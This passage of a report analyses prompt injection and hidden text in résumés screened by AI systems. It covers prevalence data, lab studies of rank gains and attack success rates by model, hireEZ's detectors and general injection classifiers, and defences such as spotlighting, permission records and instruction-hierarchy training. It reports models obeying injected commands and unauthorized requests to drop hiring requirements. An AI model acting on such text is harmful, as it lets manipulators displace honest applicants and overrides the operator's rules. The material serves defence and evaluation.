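| Augey and colleagues | Résumés on Indeed with injected instructions | at least 0.01% |
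| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with hidden instructions | 0.04% and 0.11% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with any hidden manipulation | 0.91% and 1.19% |
| Greenhouse's estimate, in The Star | Résumés with a trick of some kind | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup, in The Star | AI-scanned résumés with hidden text | about 10% |
| Greenhouse's survey | Job seekers who say they have used hidden text | 41% |

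An operator with no data of its own could reasonably start by assuming that 1 résumé in 100 is manipulated and that at most 1 in 1,000 contains a command. It should replace these assumptions with its own figures as soon as it can.

### How far one sentence moves a résumé in a ranking

Baxi and colleagues tested both the sentence of praise described earlier and a command to place the candidate above everyone else. They also varied how many of the ten applicants for an IT support job added either sentence. They wrote artificial résumés from a single template and used years of experience as the measure of quality. The job required five years, and every candidate had either five or ten.

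In each round, they shuffled the résumés and had the model rank them with and without the added sentence. They measured the effect as the average rank gain:

rank gain = (1/*R*) × Σ (*bᵣ* − *aᵣ*)

Here *R* is the number of rounds, *bᵣ* is the résumé's rank in round *r* without any injection, and *aᵣ* is its rank with the injection. A résumé that moves from seventh to third gains four places. The success rate is the share of rounds with a gain above zero. The table gives the average gains over 100 rounds when only one of the ten résumés contains the sentence.

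| Résumé with the added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Ten years' experience, in a mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Five years' experience, in a mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

The gains in the first row are larger than they look, because the average position among ten candidates is 5.5 and a sentence that always put its résumé first would gain only 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek-V3.2, each sentence came close to that maximum. GPT-4o-mini responded much more to the command than to praise.

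In the mixed pool, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five. Judging by the results Baxi and colleagues report, the command on DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to have normally lifted less experienced candidates above more experienced ones, although they write that this could happen "occasionally". Even if the model had always put the less experienced candidates in the bottom five places, their average rank would have been eighth. A gain of 6.5 places from there gives an average rank of 1.5, above nearly all the candidates with twice the experience. All ten met the job's minimum, though, so the experiment did not test whether an unqualified person could win.

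Individual jumps can also be much larger than the average. With DeepSeek-V3.2, praise moved the less experienced candidates up by 3.0 places on average, but they rose in only 41 percent of rounds. In those rounds they must have gained more than seven places on average. An employer who interviews the top three would therefore often see no effect, but would at other times shortlist a candidate who would otherwise have ranked near the bottom.

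The advantage shrank as more applicants used the trick. With equal candidates and DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten résumés contained the sentence. Part of the decline in rank gain was unavoidable because the candidates share ten places. If five inject, they can gain at most 2.5 places each on average, and if all ten do, the average gain must be zero. But this doesn't explain the whole decline. If the model had still moved the last two honest candidates to the bottom, about two-thirds of the other eight would have risen. Almost none did, so the sentence seems to have had little effect once nearly everyone used it.

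Employers can't count on this protection. If 1 résumé in 880 contains commands, a pool of 500 applicants has about a 43 percent chance of including at least one such résumé, and it will rarely include more than two. Real applicant pools therefore resemble the experiment in which only one applicant injected commands, where the gains were largest. Honest applicants lose places as a result, though Baxi and colleagues did not measure the effect on them separately.

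Random variation is unlikely to explain the large gains. A model might order ten equal résumés differently each time, but random ordering would produce an average gain near zero. Baxi and colleagues also set the model's temperature low, which makes its answers less random. The bigger limitation is that the test was unrealistic. The model received clean text for one job, with no PDF extraction, keyword filter or recruiter, and the researchers did not model who would have been interviewed.

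### Differences between models

Mu and colleagues tested more models and more kinds of manipulation, with one résumé at a time. They randomly sampled 150 job-candidate pairs from real LinkedIn profiles and job postings in 14 fields. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the model's match label. The table gives success rates for some of the models without added defences, averaged over the four places where they inserted the text.

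| Model | Command | Invented experience | Hidden keywords | False claim that the job's requirements have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 21% | 17% | 9% | 38% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 13% | 40% | 7% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 29% | 14% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 8% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 27% | 9% | 49% |

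The reasoning setting controls how much a model reasons before answering. For GPT-5 Mini, raising it from minimal to high cut the average success rate from about 95 percent to about 21 percent. An operator might choose minimal reasoning to save money or time without realising that it also affects security.

A newer model isn't necessarily safer either. About 91 percent of attacks succeeded against the full GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, compared with 39 percent against the older GPT-4o Mini. Mu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's safety training may focus on whether an answer is harmful, and a favourable label looks harmless, but they did not test this explanation.

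Hidden keywords were the weakest attack on most models, with success rates of 7 to 23 percent on all but the GPT-5 models with minimal reasoning. Yet hidden skills were the most common manipulation in the hireEZ résumés, so applicants mostly use a method that has relatively little effect on language models. It may work better on the keyword filters that many platforms still run first. False claims about the job's requirements were usually the strongest attack, but Zhang and colleagues list no such category among the manipulations they found.

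The categories overlap, which makes it harder to say why an attack worked. Mu and colleagues' invented-experience attack also stated that the candidate met every requirement, and their false-job-requirements attack also told the model which label to give. These attacks may therefore have succeeded partly because of the added verdict or command.

Mu and colleagues do not seem to have controlled for variation between runs. They used each model's default temperature and do not report repeating any runs or scoring the same unchanged résumé twice. A model that sometimes gives a borderline candidate a different label would produce "successful attacks" even if the added text did nothing. Such variation can't explain a rate of 95 percent, but it could account for much of a rate of 7 or 8 percent. Scoring every original résumé twice and counting how many labels rise would provide a baseline to compare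 with the result for the altered résumés.

Success rates also depend on how highly a model rates candidates before any manipulation, so a lower success rate may just reflect higher initial ratings. In a separate comparison of 463 unaltered pairs, a small DeepSeek model rated 34 percent of candidates a strong match, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated only 1 percent that highly. Candidates who already have the top label can't rise, so no attack could succeed on more than about two-thirds of the DeepSeek model's candidates.

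The same comparison included a third model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, and all three models gave the same label to only 21 percent of the pairs. Three annotators with experience of software and machine-learning hiring did not do much better, all agreeing on 20 of the 61 pairs they labelled. With so much disagreement about who is a good match, a higher label after an attack isn't always a worse decision.

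To get around this, Mu and colleagues looked at 19 pairs that all three annotators had judged unsuitable. Manipulation raised the share that the models rated a potential or strong match from about 5 percent to an average of 42 percent across the models and attacks. The sample is small, but this is the clearest evidence that injected text can get an obviously unsuitable candidate past a model.

### Interviews gained and lost

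No public study links a hidden prompt to a real hiring outcome. Zhang and colleagues had no hiring records and chose not to test attacks on live systems. Kingery quotes one of them, Neil Gong, as saying that a few years ago these attacks "would have been completely effective", but their study contains no evidence for that.

Where data is missing, people rely on applicants' stories. The Star describes a recent graduate who sent about 60 applications for psychology jobs and got one interview. After adding hidden prompts, the graduate sent about 30 more and got six interviews, followed by a job. If the prompts had no effect, a split at least this favourable would happen by luck about once in 200 tries. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many people have tried the trick. Among 2,000 applicants with similar numbers of applications and interviews, about ten would have such a story by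 chance, and they would be the most likely to tell it. The graduate also sent the two batches at different times, perhaps to different kinds of employers.

Another applicant in The Star's article, the technology consultant Fame Razak, added hidden praise to a résumé and received five interview invitations within days of uploading it to Indeed, but it is unknown how many the old résumé would have received. At least one recruiter rejected Razak after finding the text. Natalie Park, a recruiter for the software company Commercetools, finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidates who use it.

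Recruiters can't count the attempts that fooled them, so when they say the trick doesn't work, as they often do, their evidence is one-sided too. The recruiter Mike Peditto told Rumage that very few companies simply ask ChatGPT whether a candidate is good, and that a person still reads the résumé after the software recommends it. His point is fair for employers who read every résumé, but it is less reassuring when a recruiter reads only the top 20 of 500, because a manipulated ranking determines which 20 those are.

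ManpowerGroup's executives have given different impressions of whether résumé manipulation works. In 2024 its chief innovation officer, Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, said that white text works, and Fortune (2024) quotes his estimate that it might explain 10 or 15 percent of the variability between accepted and rejected résumés. Less than a year later, Leaming told Dodds that the odds of getting past a modern system were "incredibly slim", though The Star reports that some prompts get through ManpowerGroup's checks and are discovered only afterwards.

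The laboratory results are also becoming outdated, because providers have replaced several of the models that Baxi and Mu tested. Given the gap between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5, the successors can't be assumed to be safer. An operator can get more relevant evidence by taking the résumés in its archive that its detector has flagged, scoring each one again with the hidden text removed, and counting how many drop off the shortlist. It would also need to rescore the same résumés with the hidden text left in, to see how many drop off by chance.

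## Checking documents for text that people cannot see

Software can find hidden text in a résumé by comparing the page a person sees with the text an extraction tool pulls from the file. Words that appear only in the extracted text are worth checking. The comparison doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it can expose a hidden list of skills as well as a hidden command. A filter that reads only the extracted text can't tell that a skill was hidden, because hidden and visible skills look the same in plain text.

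Recruiters sometimes make the comparison by hand. The Star describes how Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, changed all the text in an engineering applicant's résumé to black and found a line addressed to ChatGPT at the bottom. His method works for one file and one way of hiding text, but a platform has to check thousands of files for text hidden in many ways, without mistaking an honest résumé that converted badly for an attempt to cheat.

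### hireEZ's two detectors

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, and hireEZ now runs both in its production systems. The Hybrid Cascade Detector, which produced the 1 percent prevalence figure, applies cheap visual rules to every file and sends only suspicious excerpts to a language model. The rules measure four things about each piece of text in the PDF:

- the size of the print
- the difference between the text's colour and the background behind it
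- how much the brightness varies across the area where the text should appear, because letters create contrast and a blank area has none
- how much of that area contains anything other than background

The last two measurements use a picture of the page, so they can catch text that barely shows up even if its listed size and colour look normal.

About 98 percent of résumés pass these checks, and the detector doesn't examine them further. In this study, GPT-5 labels each suspicious excerpt in the rest as either an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident. One manipulative excerpt is enough to flag the résumé. The detector also records where the excerpt is, so a reviewer can go straight to it.

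The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer turns every page of a document into an image and gives GPT-5 the images together with all the extracted text. The model looks for text that is missing from the images and assesses whether someone hid it on purpose. This comparison doesn't need a separate rule for each way of hiding text, so it may catch methods that the cascade's designers did not anticipate.

The cascade takes 1.35 seconds per résumé on average and costs about $0.0001 in model fees. The image comparison takes 24.82 seconds and costs $0.0134. A platform that receives a million résumés a day would pay about $100 a day for the cascade or $13,400 for the image comparison.

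The image comparison also fails on some files. Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on 83,277 résumés but got valid results from both for only 62,029, a loss of about a quarter. They attribute this mainly to timeouts on unusually long résumés, such as those over 20 pages, although it seems unlikely that a quarter of résumés are that long. They suggest comparing one page or section at a time to keep each request short. An operator still needs a fallback for files that time out, because those files remain unchecked.

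### Precision and false alarms

Zhang and colleagues checked flagged résumés by hand. They counted a résumé as manipulated if the excerpt was actually in the file, was hard for a reader to see, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

Both detectors flagged 517 résumés, and all 100 that the researchers sampled from these were manipulated. The cascade alone flagged 276 more, and 60 of the 100 sampled were manipulated. The image comparison alone flagged 85, and the researchers confirmed 41 after checking them all. The cascade therefore found about 683 manipulated résumés (517 + 0.6 × 276) among the 793 it flagged, a precision of 86.1 percent. The image comparison found 558 (517 + 41) among the 602 it flagged, a precision of 92.7 percent.

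The same counts show the effect of combining the detectors. Together they found about 724 manipulated résumés, and the last column gives the share of these that each policy would catch.

| Flag a résumé when | Flagged | Manipulated (estimate) | Precision | Share of the 724 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cascade flags it | 793 | 683 | 86.1% | 94% |
| the image comparison flags it | 602 | 558 | 92.7% | 77% |
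| either one flags it | 878 | 724 | 82% | 100% |
| both flag it | 517 | 517 | about 100% | 71% |

The last column overstates recall because it leaves out manipulated résumés that both detectors missed, but it is still useful for choosing between the two. The image comparison costs 134 times as much as the cascade and finds fewer manipulated résumés, so most platforms have little reason to run it on every file. It could recheck the 1 percent or so of files that the cascade flags. In this sample, requiring both detectors to flag a file would have removed nearly all the false alarms, but it would also have cleared about 166 manipulated résumés that the cascade had caught.

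The two detectors raise false alarms for different reasons. The cascade's false alarms come mostly from design elements and templates, such as decorative text in the background colour, watermark fragments left by conversion software, and oddly formatted headers and footers. This text really is hidden, but nobody put it there to influence a ranking. The image comparison's false alarms often come from the model sometimes mislabelling visible text as hidden. A reviewer can quickly dismiss that error by looking at the page. Template artefacts are harder to judge because the reviewer has to guess why the text is there.

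Both precision figures also depend on how the operator words the request to the model. *When Benchmarks Lie*, a 2026 study, used a Llama model to look for indirect injections and tried four versions of the request on about 10,000 texts. One version caught 11 percent of the injections. Another caught 93 percent but also flagged 91 percent of a set of harmless emails. The cascade may be less sensitive to wording, because its model judges short excerpts that visual rules have already selected, while the Llama model judged whole texts. An operator that changes the request or the model should still measure precision again.

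The model that judges an excerpt also reads text from the applicant, which may contain a command. Barach notes that a language model used as a detector can follow instructions just like the model it protects. The visual rules don't have this weakness, so an operator can log everything they flag, whatever the model concludes.

### What a clean sample of 100 can establish

Precision only describes the résumés that a detector flagged. The evidence on misses comes from the clean sample of 100 résumés, drawn from the 61,151 that both detectors had cleared. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this sample that misses are probably rare, but it is too small to establish that. It only supports the upper limit of 3 percent mentioned earlier.

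Suppose a share *p* of the cleared résumés contains hidden manipulation. The chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of them is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

If 1 percent of documents contain hidden text, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of including none of them, so a clean sample would be unsurprising. If 3 percent do, the chance is about 5 percent, the conventional statistical cutoff. For a sample of *n* documents with no cases, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

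Three percent of 61,151 résumés is about 1,800, twice the 878 that the two detectors flagged in total. If the detectors missed that many manipulated résumés, together they would have caught fewer than three in ten.

This is an upper limit, and the true number is probably much lower. If the two detectors' misses are unrelated, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many résumés both missed. The image comparison flagged 517 of the roughly 683 manipulated résumés that the cascade found, or 76 percent. If it also found 76 percent of those the cascade missed, the 41 it found would come from a total of about 54, leaving only 13 that both missed. But both detectors use GPT-5 and look for text that is hard to see, so they are likely to miss some of the same résumés. The evidence is consistent with anything from about a dozen misses to 1,800.

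A larger sample would narrow the range. If an operator checked 3,000 cleared résumés and found nothing, the ceiling would fall to 0.1 percent, or about 60 résumés in a pool of this size. The work is slow because the reviewer has no flagged excerpt and must compare the whole document, but a team that checked 60 a week would finish in a year.

The rule of three also applies to false alarms. Barach's detector flagged none of 32 clean résumés, but it could still wrongly flag up to about 9 percent of honest applicants.

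### General injection classifiers and the base rate

An operator could instead buy or download a general injection classifier, a model trained to recognise injected commands in any kind of text. Many of these are fast and easy to add because they need only the extracted text. Zhang and colleagues tested three general detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated. PromptGuard is a small classifier from Meta, PromptArmor uses a reasoning model to check whether the text contains an injection, and DataSentinel is a language model further trained to be sensitive to injected instructions. The counts below are calculated from the study's reported precision and recall.

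| Detector | Recall | Precision | Résumés flagged | Manipulated | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87% | 0.9% | about 9,700 | 87 | about 9,600 |
| PromptArmor | 7% | 58.3% | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5% | 45.5% | 11 | 5 | 6 |

DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100 manipulated résumés, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that it catches 87 percent of them. But those 87 made up only 0.9 percent of the résumés it flagged, which means it flagged about 9,700 (87 ÷ 0.009), nearly the whole pile. Manipulated résumés were 1 percent of the pile, so a flagged résumé was slightly less likely to be manipulated than one picked at random.

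Because manipulation is rare, a large share of even a good detector's flags can be wrong. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of manipulated résumés and wrongly flags only 1 percent of honest ones. In the same pile of 100 manipulated and 9,900 honest résumés, it would flag 99 of each, so half of its flags would be wrong. To reach its 86 percent precision, the cascade had to keep false alarms to about 0.2 percent of honest résumés. When a vendor quotes a detection rate, the buyer should therefore also ask what share of honest résumés the product flags.

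The comparison with hireEZ's detectors is biased in their favor, though. The 100 manipulated résumés were ones that both detectors had already caught, and the 9,900 honest ones came from the pool that both had cleared, so the two detectors would necessarily score perfectly on this test set. A general classifier also could not get credit for finding manipulation that they had missed. If a résumé labeled honest contained a visible command, flagging it would have counted as a false alarm.

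Another reason for the low recall of PromptArmor and PromptGuard is that they look for commands, not hidden skills. If the 100 test cases had the usual mix of the two, only about ten contained commands, so a detector that caught every command and nothing else would have had a recall of about 10 percent. The result shows that these products don't solve the résumé problem, but it is weaker evidence of how well they recognise commands.

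Newer classifiers may do better, but scores on public tests are a poor way to judge them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of them on the records, lists and confirmations that software returns to AI agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks. The share of harmless text flagged ranged from none to over 90 percent, depending on the classifier. One classifier, PIGuard, gave its highest possible injection score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. When set to allow 1 percent false alarms, it caught 95 percent of the injections in one public test set and 2 percent in another.

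Liu attributes the gap to the form of the training data. PIGuard had trained on complete examples from the test set where it did well. It had also seen many of the attacks from another collection as short prompts, but it was no better at finding those attacks inside longer records than ones it had never seen. None of Liu's test sets consists of résumés, so a hiring platform can't tell from these results which detector would work best and would have to test them on its own files. The version also matters. Zhang and colleagues used Meta's original Prompt Guard, which flagged 32 percent of the harmless outputs in one of Liu's tests, while its two successors flagged less than 1 percent.

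Applicants who write about security are at particular risk of a false alarm, such as a security engineer whose résumé describes testing chatbots for prompt injection. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained classifiers that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A classifier with a score that high still flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related texts from public sources. Adding harmless texts that resemble attacks to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on similar texts, but many remained on the public texts. Shire and Kim chose the public texts to provoke errors, so the one-third rate does not predict the rate in ordinary traffic.

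*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that first searches a document for passages that resemble instructions to a model. It then makes an image of only that part of the page, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and reports suspicious words that the OCR did not find. This avoids flagging someone who openly writes about prompt injection. Among 3,257 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference, the tool raised three alarms, all false. In two of them, the OCR misread characters from non-English alphabets. The same error could affect applicants who write their names or schools in another script.

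PhantomLint also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one, including 65 CVs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Murray found many of the documents by searching the web for well-known attack phrases, and the tool's list contains similar phrases. The tool took 44 to 68 seconds per file on a laptop. Its main limitation for hiring is that it misses hidden lists of skills, because it only checks the visibility of text that resembles an instruction.

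### When the page and the text differ but nothing is hidden

A PDF can mislead a model even if every word on the page is visible. The format stores the shapes to draw separately from the characters that software should read, partly so that screen readers and search functions work. If the two don't match, an extraction tool can return text that differs from what the page shows. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) identifies 25 kinds of mismatch and reports tests of seven commercial AI services. Each service passed on the wrong text for at least 12 of the 25 kinds.

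The text a tool extracts can differ from what a person sees even without an attacker. If a résumé has two columns, the tool may read them in the wrong order and attach a job title to the wrong employer. An honest applicant then gets a score based on an incorrect work history.

Filters for hidden text cover only part of this problem. Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader, a PDF extraction tool that advertises protection against prompt injection, and found that its filters stopped 3 of 11 kinds of hidden text. The filters did not address cases where the extracted words differ from the visible ones. Another service, Kimi, mostly removed hidden paragraphs but missed short hidden additions inside visible lines. A single extra word can matter in a résumé, for example by turning a course someone attended into a qualification.

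Liu and Ming also built a scanner that looks for structures in a PDF that could cause a mismatch. It takes under 0.3 seconds per file, but its results depend heavily on how people made their files. It reported a serious font problem in 0.24 percent of PDFs from the web and 6.81 percent of academic papers. They inspected 30 of these reports and found that all were harmless. Most resulted from LaTeX, typesetting software popular with scientists. A platform that treated such reports as evidence of cheating would wrongly suspect far more academics than other applicants. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner only to choose files for a closer comparison.

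### Removing text, reading the page or flagging the file

An operator can remove hidden text before the model sees it. Removing text by mistake usually does little harm to an honest applicant, because the recruiter couldn't read it anyway. The rules for removal can therefore be stricter than those for flagging, where a mistake puts an innocent person under suspicion. However, scanned documents often contain an invisible layer of text that scanning software added to make them searchable, and a tool that removes all invisible text would leave such a résumé blank. The tool needs to check whether the invisible words match the ones in the image.

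In Barach's simulated test, removing content that a browser would not display cut successful attacks from 72 of 72 to 24. Adding filters for disguised characters and known commands cut them to 12, all of which used reworded commands. The test used short artificial résumés and did not include PDFs, so the numbers won't carry over to a real platform. Still, cleaning the document appears to help most against hidden text and much less against new wording. Removing text without a record destroys evidence, so the operator should keep the original file and a log of what the software removed.

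Alternatively, the operator can ignore the extracted text and give the model images of the pages, or text produced from those images by OCR. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest protection against mismatches, because the model gets the same page as the recruiter. The operator has to do this for every file. Google's Gemini web chat resisted all 25 mismatches in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, but 21 of them worked at 120 pages, apparently because the service had switched to extracted text. Users got no sign of the change. Few résumés are that long, but an operator that saves money by using extracted text for files above a certain length is vulnerable in the same way, even if its limit is much lower.

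Converting pages to images and reading them with OCR takes longer and introduces its own errors. On Liu and Ming's collection of academic papers, this process took over 20 seconds per file. Misread words could lower an honest applicant's score, especially if the layout is unusual or the text is in several languages.

Flagging keeps the evidence and lets a person consider innocent explanations, but it creates work. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, the cascade would flag about 128 of every 10,000 résumés, including about 18 from honest applicants, which is manageable for most platforms. Flagging alone does not change the score, so the software must also hold back the file or remove the hidden text before scoring. If the platform ranks applicants before anyone reviews the flagged files, the hidden text may already have pushed another applicant off the shortlist.

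An operator could combine these options by removing hidden text from every résumé, ranking the cleaned version, and sending the cascade's findings to a reviewer. A general classifier could then look for commands in the remaining text. Microsoft (2025) similarly uses its own classifier, Prompt Shields, as one of several layers, which also include isolating untrusted text and limiting the damage an attack can do.

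### What hiring platforms say they do

Apart from hireEZ, hiring companies have published little about how well their checks work. *3 Tactics Candidates Use to Outsmart Your Screening Tools* (2025), from the recruiting software company Breezy HR, tells employers that most applicant tracking systems automatically strip formatting from résumés, but gives no evidence.

The claim is also ambiguous, because it could mean removing the formatting or removing the words. Removing the formatting from white text lets a recruiter see it in the extracted version. The law firm Mintz makes this point in *AI Prompt Injections*, where it advises employers to ask vendors how they detect hidden text. But the model still reads the words, and only deleting them keeps them out of the score. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) reports, from the applicant's side, that some extraction tools take in hidden text,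 others expose it and others garble it.

hackajob, a hiring platform for technology jobs, makes a more specific claim. According to hackajob's *Whitefonting in CVs* (2025), the company uploaded real CVs with hidden text and found that none of the hidden skills reached the candidates' profiles and that hidden commands had no effect. It also displays any text pasted into its profile editor in the normal colour. That last measure is easy to verify and removes one hiding place completely. The rest is harder to assess, because hackajob doesn't give the number of CVs or explain how its software excludes the text. Its promise that the trick "never will" work goes beyond anything a test could show.

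Indeed's study *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) compared how well different models and prompting techniques resisted résumés designed to make the software overestimate a candidate's qualifications.

Employers also need to check what a product detects. Breezy HR recommends its Resume Audit feature in an article about hidden prompts and keywords, but describes it as a check for copied or AI-written content, bot-like timing and suspiciously perfect matches with the job description. None of these checks compares the visible page with the extracted text. The audit could therefore flag an honest résumé that the applicant tidied up with ChatGPT and miss one with a few extra skills hidden in it.

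### Manipulation in plain sight

Comparing page and text cannot find manipulation that is visible on the page. In Barach's test, the detector caught every résumé with concealed text and missed four others, all with reworded commands in ordinary print. Barach argues that this leaves applicants with a dilemma, because the visual checks can catch a hidden command and the recruiter can see a visible one. This argument holds as long as a recruiter reads the résumé. If the recruiter opens only the top-ranked résumés, a visible command can help an applicant get onto the shortlist before the recruiter has a chance to see it. Even then, the recruiter might miss a command on the last page of a long résumé.

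The hireEZ figures don't cover plainly visible text, because Zhang and colleagues counted only text that a reader would struggle to see. A general classifier can catch some visible commands, which is the best reason to run one alongside the visual checks. It has much less to detect when the text contains no command, as in the sentence of praise that Baxi and colleagues tested. Applicants often praise themselves in résumés, so a detector strict enough to flag that sentence would also flag many honest people.

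## Separating the operator's instructions from untrusted text

Checking a document can remove hidden text, but a command in visible text still reaches the model with the rest of the résumé. The operator can then try to help the model tell instructions from material to assess, either by writing the prompt more carefully or by choosing a model that its provider has trained to make the distinction. Both approaches have cut attacks sharply in tests, but the results vary widely between models, and some versions harm honest applicants more than cheats.

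### Warnings, delimiters and marked words

The simplest measure is a warning in the operator's instructions that the résumé is evidence about the candidate and never a source of instructions. The warning takes almost no effort to add, but the model still has to identify where the résumé begins and ends, which is hard if the prompt also contains a job description and a recruiter's request.

Delimiters are labels that mark the start and end of the résumé. They help only if the applicant can't imitate them. If an applicant writes a closing label into the résumé, the text after it could look like the operator's. Software can remove exact copies of the label or use a random one for each request, but it can't recognise everything a model might mistake for a boundary.

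Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks the untrusted text throughout. In one version, called datamarking, the software replaces every space in the résumé with an unusual character, so "five years of nursing" becomes "five^years^of^nursing". A command in the résumé gets the same marks, so the model has a sign of where it came from even in the middle of a long document, far from any label.

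Another version encodes the whole résumé, for example in Base64, as a string of letters and digits that no longer looks like sentences. The operator instructs the model to decode the string and treat the result as the candidate's text. The model must decode accurately, since a mistake could misstate an honest applicant's qualifications.

### A record of who may change the rules

Recruiters, as well as applicants, may try to influence a résumé screener. A recruiter might ask it to overlook a friend's missing licence. The same request could be legitimate from a human resources administrator with the authority to grant exceptions. A model that treats all such requests alike will either block the administrator or let any recruiter override the hiring policy.

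Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, propose a reference architecture for résumé screening that deals with both recruiters and applicants. It has five parts:

- Intake software collects the application and prepares its text.
- Authority and provenance controls tell the model where each input came from and who may change what.
- The model assesses the candidate against the job requirements and screening rules.
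- An assessment record stores the result, with the rules and permissions that applied.
- People or software review the assessment and decide what happens next.

The record keeps exceptions separate from qualifications. If an administrator waives a licence requirement, the candidate may reach the shortlist, but the record should still show that the candidate has no licence. Otherwise a later reviewer can't tell whether the model found a qualification, followed an authorised exception or made a mistake.

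The permission control relies on an identifier that the application adds to the prompt when a user logs in, separate from anything the user typed. The operator's instructions list what each identifier permits. If a recruiter types an administrator's identifier into a request, or an applicant puts one in a résumé, the model should treat it as ordinary text.

Roy and colleagues tested this with four models with publicly available weights: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They used 56 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India, in fields such as software, law and medicine. Half the résumés met every requirement, and half lacked three required qualifications. In the main test, an unauthorized user asked the model to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate.

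The models complied with about 65 percent of these requests when the prompt contained only the hiring rule. Telling them that nobody could change the rules reduced this to 6 percent, and so did the permission record. Marking the user's request as well reduced it to about 1 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from stating who may grant exceptions, which the original prompt had left out and an operator can add in an afternoon.

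The ban and the permission record stopped about the same share of unauthorised requests, but only the record allows authorised ones. With the record and marking together, three of the four models complied with every authorised request. GPT-OSS-120B also rejected every unauthorised request, including those from users who falsely claimed to be administrators. By the rule of three, however, the true failure rate could still be about 5 percent, because the test covered only 56 résumés.

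The model still makes the final choice in this design, so Roy and colleagues say that the application itself must enforce permissions for actions with serious consequences. A permission record in the prompt is most useful for requests that need interpretation, such as when it is unclear whether a recruiter wants a rule explained or wants an exception to it.

### How four models handled commands in résumés

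Roy and colleagues then put the improper requests at the top, in the middle or at the end of the résumés. Some requests specified the result, some included a false claim that a manager had approved an exception, and others were meant to lower the standard of evidence with the claim that related experience was good enough at this stage. The researchers presented each résumé in five ways: as plain text, with only a warning, and with a warning plus delimiters, marked words or Base64 encoding.

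Separating the résumé from the instructions reportedly cut compliance from about 96 percent to below 6 percent. The 96 percent is unlikely to be an average for all four models, because only three complied often when given plain text. Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying even with the warning and marked words, so the drop doesn't apply to every model.

The table compares these results with a separate test of ordinary screening. For each job, the researchers removed three required qualifications from a suitable résumé. The last column gives the number of jobs for which the model then shortlisted the candidate less often.

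| Model | Commands in résumés, with protection | Jobs where missing qualifications reduced shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | Compliance fell significantly with a warning and marked words | 5 of 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Compliance fell significantly with a warning and marked words | 12 of 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | No attack succeeded with a warning, with or without delimiters or marks | 11 of 14 |
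| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Compliance continued with a warning and marked words | 2 of 14 |

The last column shows that Nemotron's yes-or-no decisions hardly changed when qualifications were missing, which may explain part of its result. It may have shortlisted some of the weak candidates even without the injected text. This is only a possibility, because the two tests used different prompts. An operator can check it by running the same weak résumés without the injected text. If the model still shortlists them, the problem is in its screening, and delimiters won't fix it.

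For GPT-OSS-120B, a one-paragraph warning was enough in this test, and marking every word added no measurable benefit. An operator using Nemotron would need a different model or another kind of protection. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the formatting, so a platform that changes its model can't assume that the old prompt will still work.

The attacks were fixed in advance, so the results don't cover applicants who study a particular defence and write text to get past it. Every attack tried to change the rules or the verdict, so the results also don't cover résumés that simply list invented skills. A warning to treat the résumé as evidence would not stop those.

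Roy and colleagues did not measure whether the warning or the marks changed the scores of honest candidates. They call this a research priority, since these protections may also lead the model to give less weight to real experience. An operator can test for this by scoring a few hundred ordinary résumés with and without the protection.

### Training a model to respect the boundary

A warning relies on a distinction that the model may never have learned properly, but providers can train models to make it. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to rank instructions by their source and follow the more privileged one when two conflict. The operator's instructions come before the user's, and text from a web page or document has no authority. A user may still ask for a shorter summary, because that doesn't conflict with the operator's instructions.

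StruQ, short for "structured queries", comes closer to the parameterised query that stops SQL injection. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the application puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate types of message. The developer trains the model on examples in which the data contains a stray instruction, so that it learns to follow only the trusted one. The model follows this separation only because of its training, whereas a database enforces it by design.

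*SecAlign* (2024) adds training examples of answers the model should avoid. Suppose the trusted instruction asks for a recipe and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the history of yoga. The training example pairs this input with a good answer, the omelette recipe, and a bad one about yoga. The model learns to prefer the first. Because both answers are harmless, the model has to learn which part of the input to obey, and can't rely on recognising dangerous requests.

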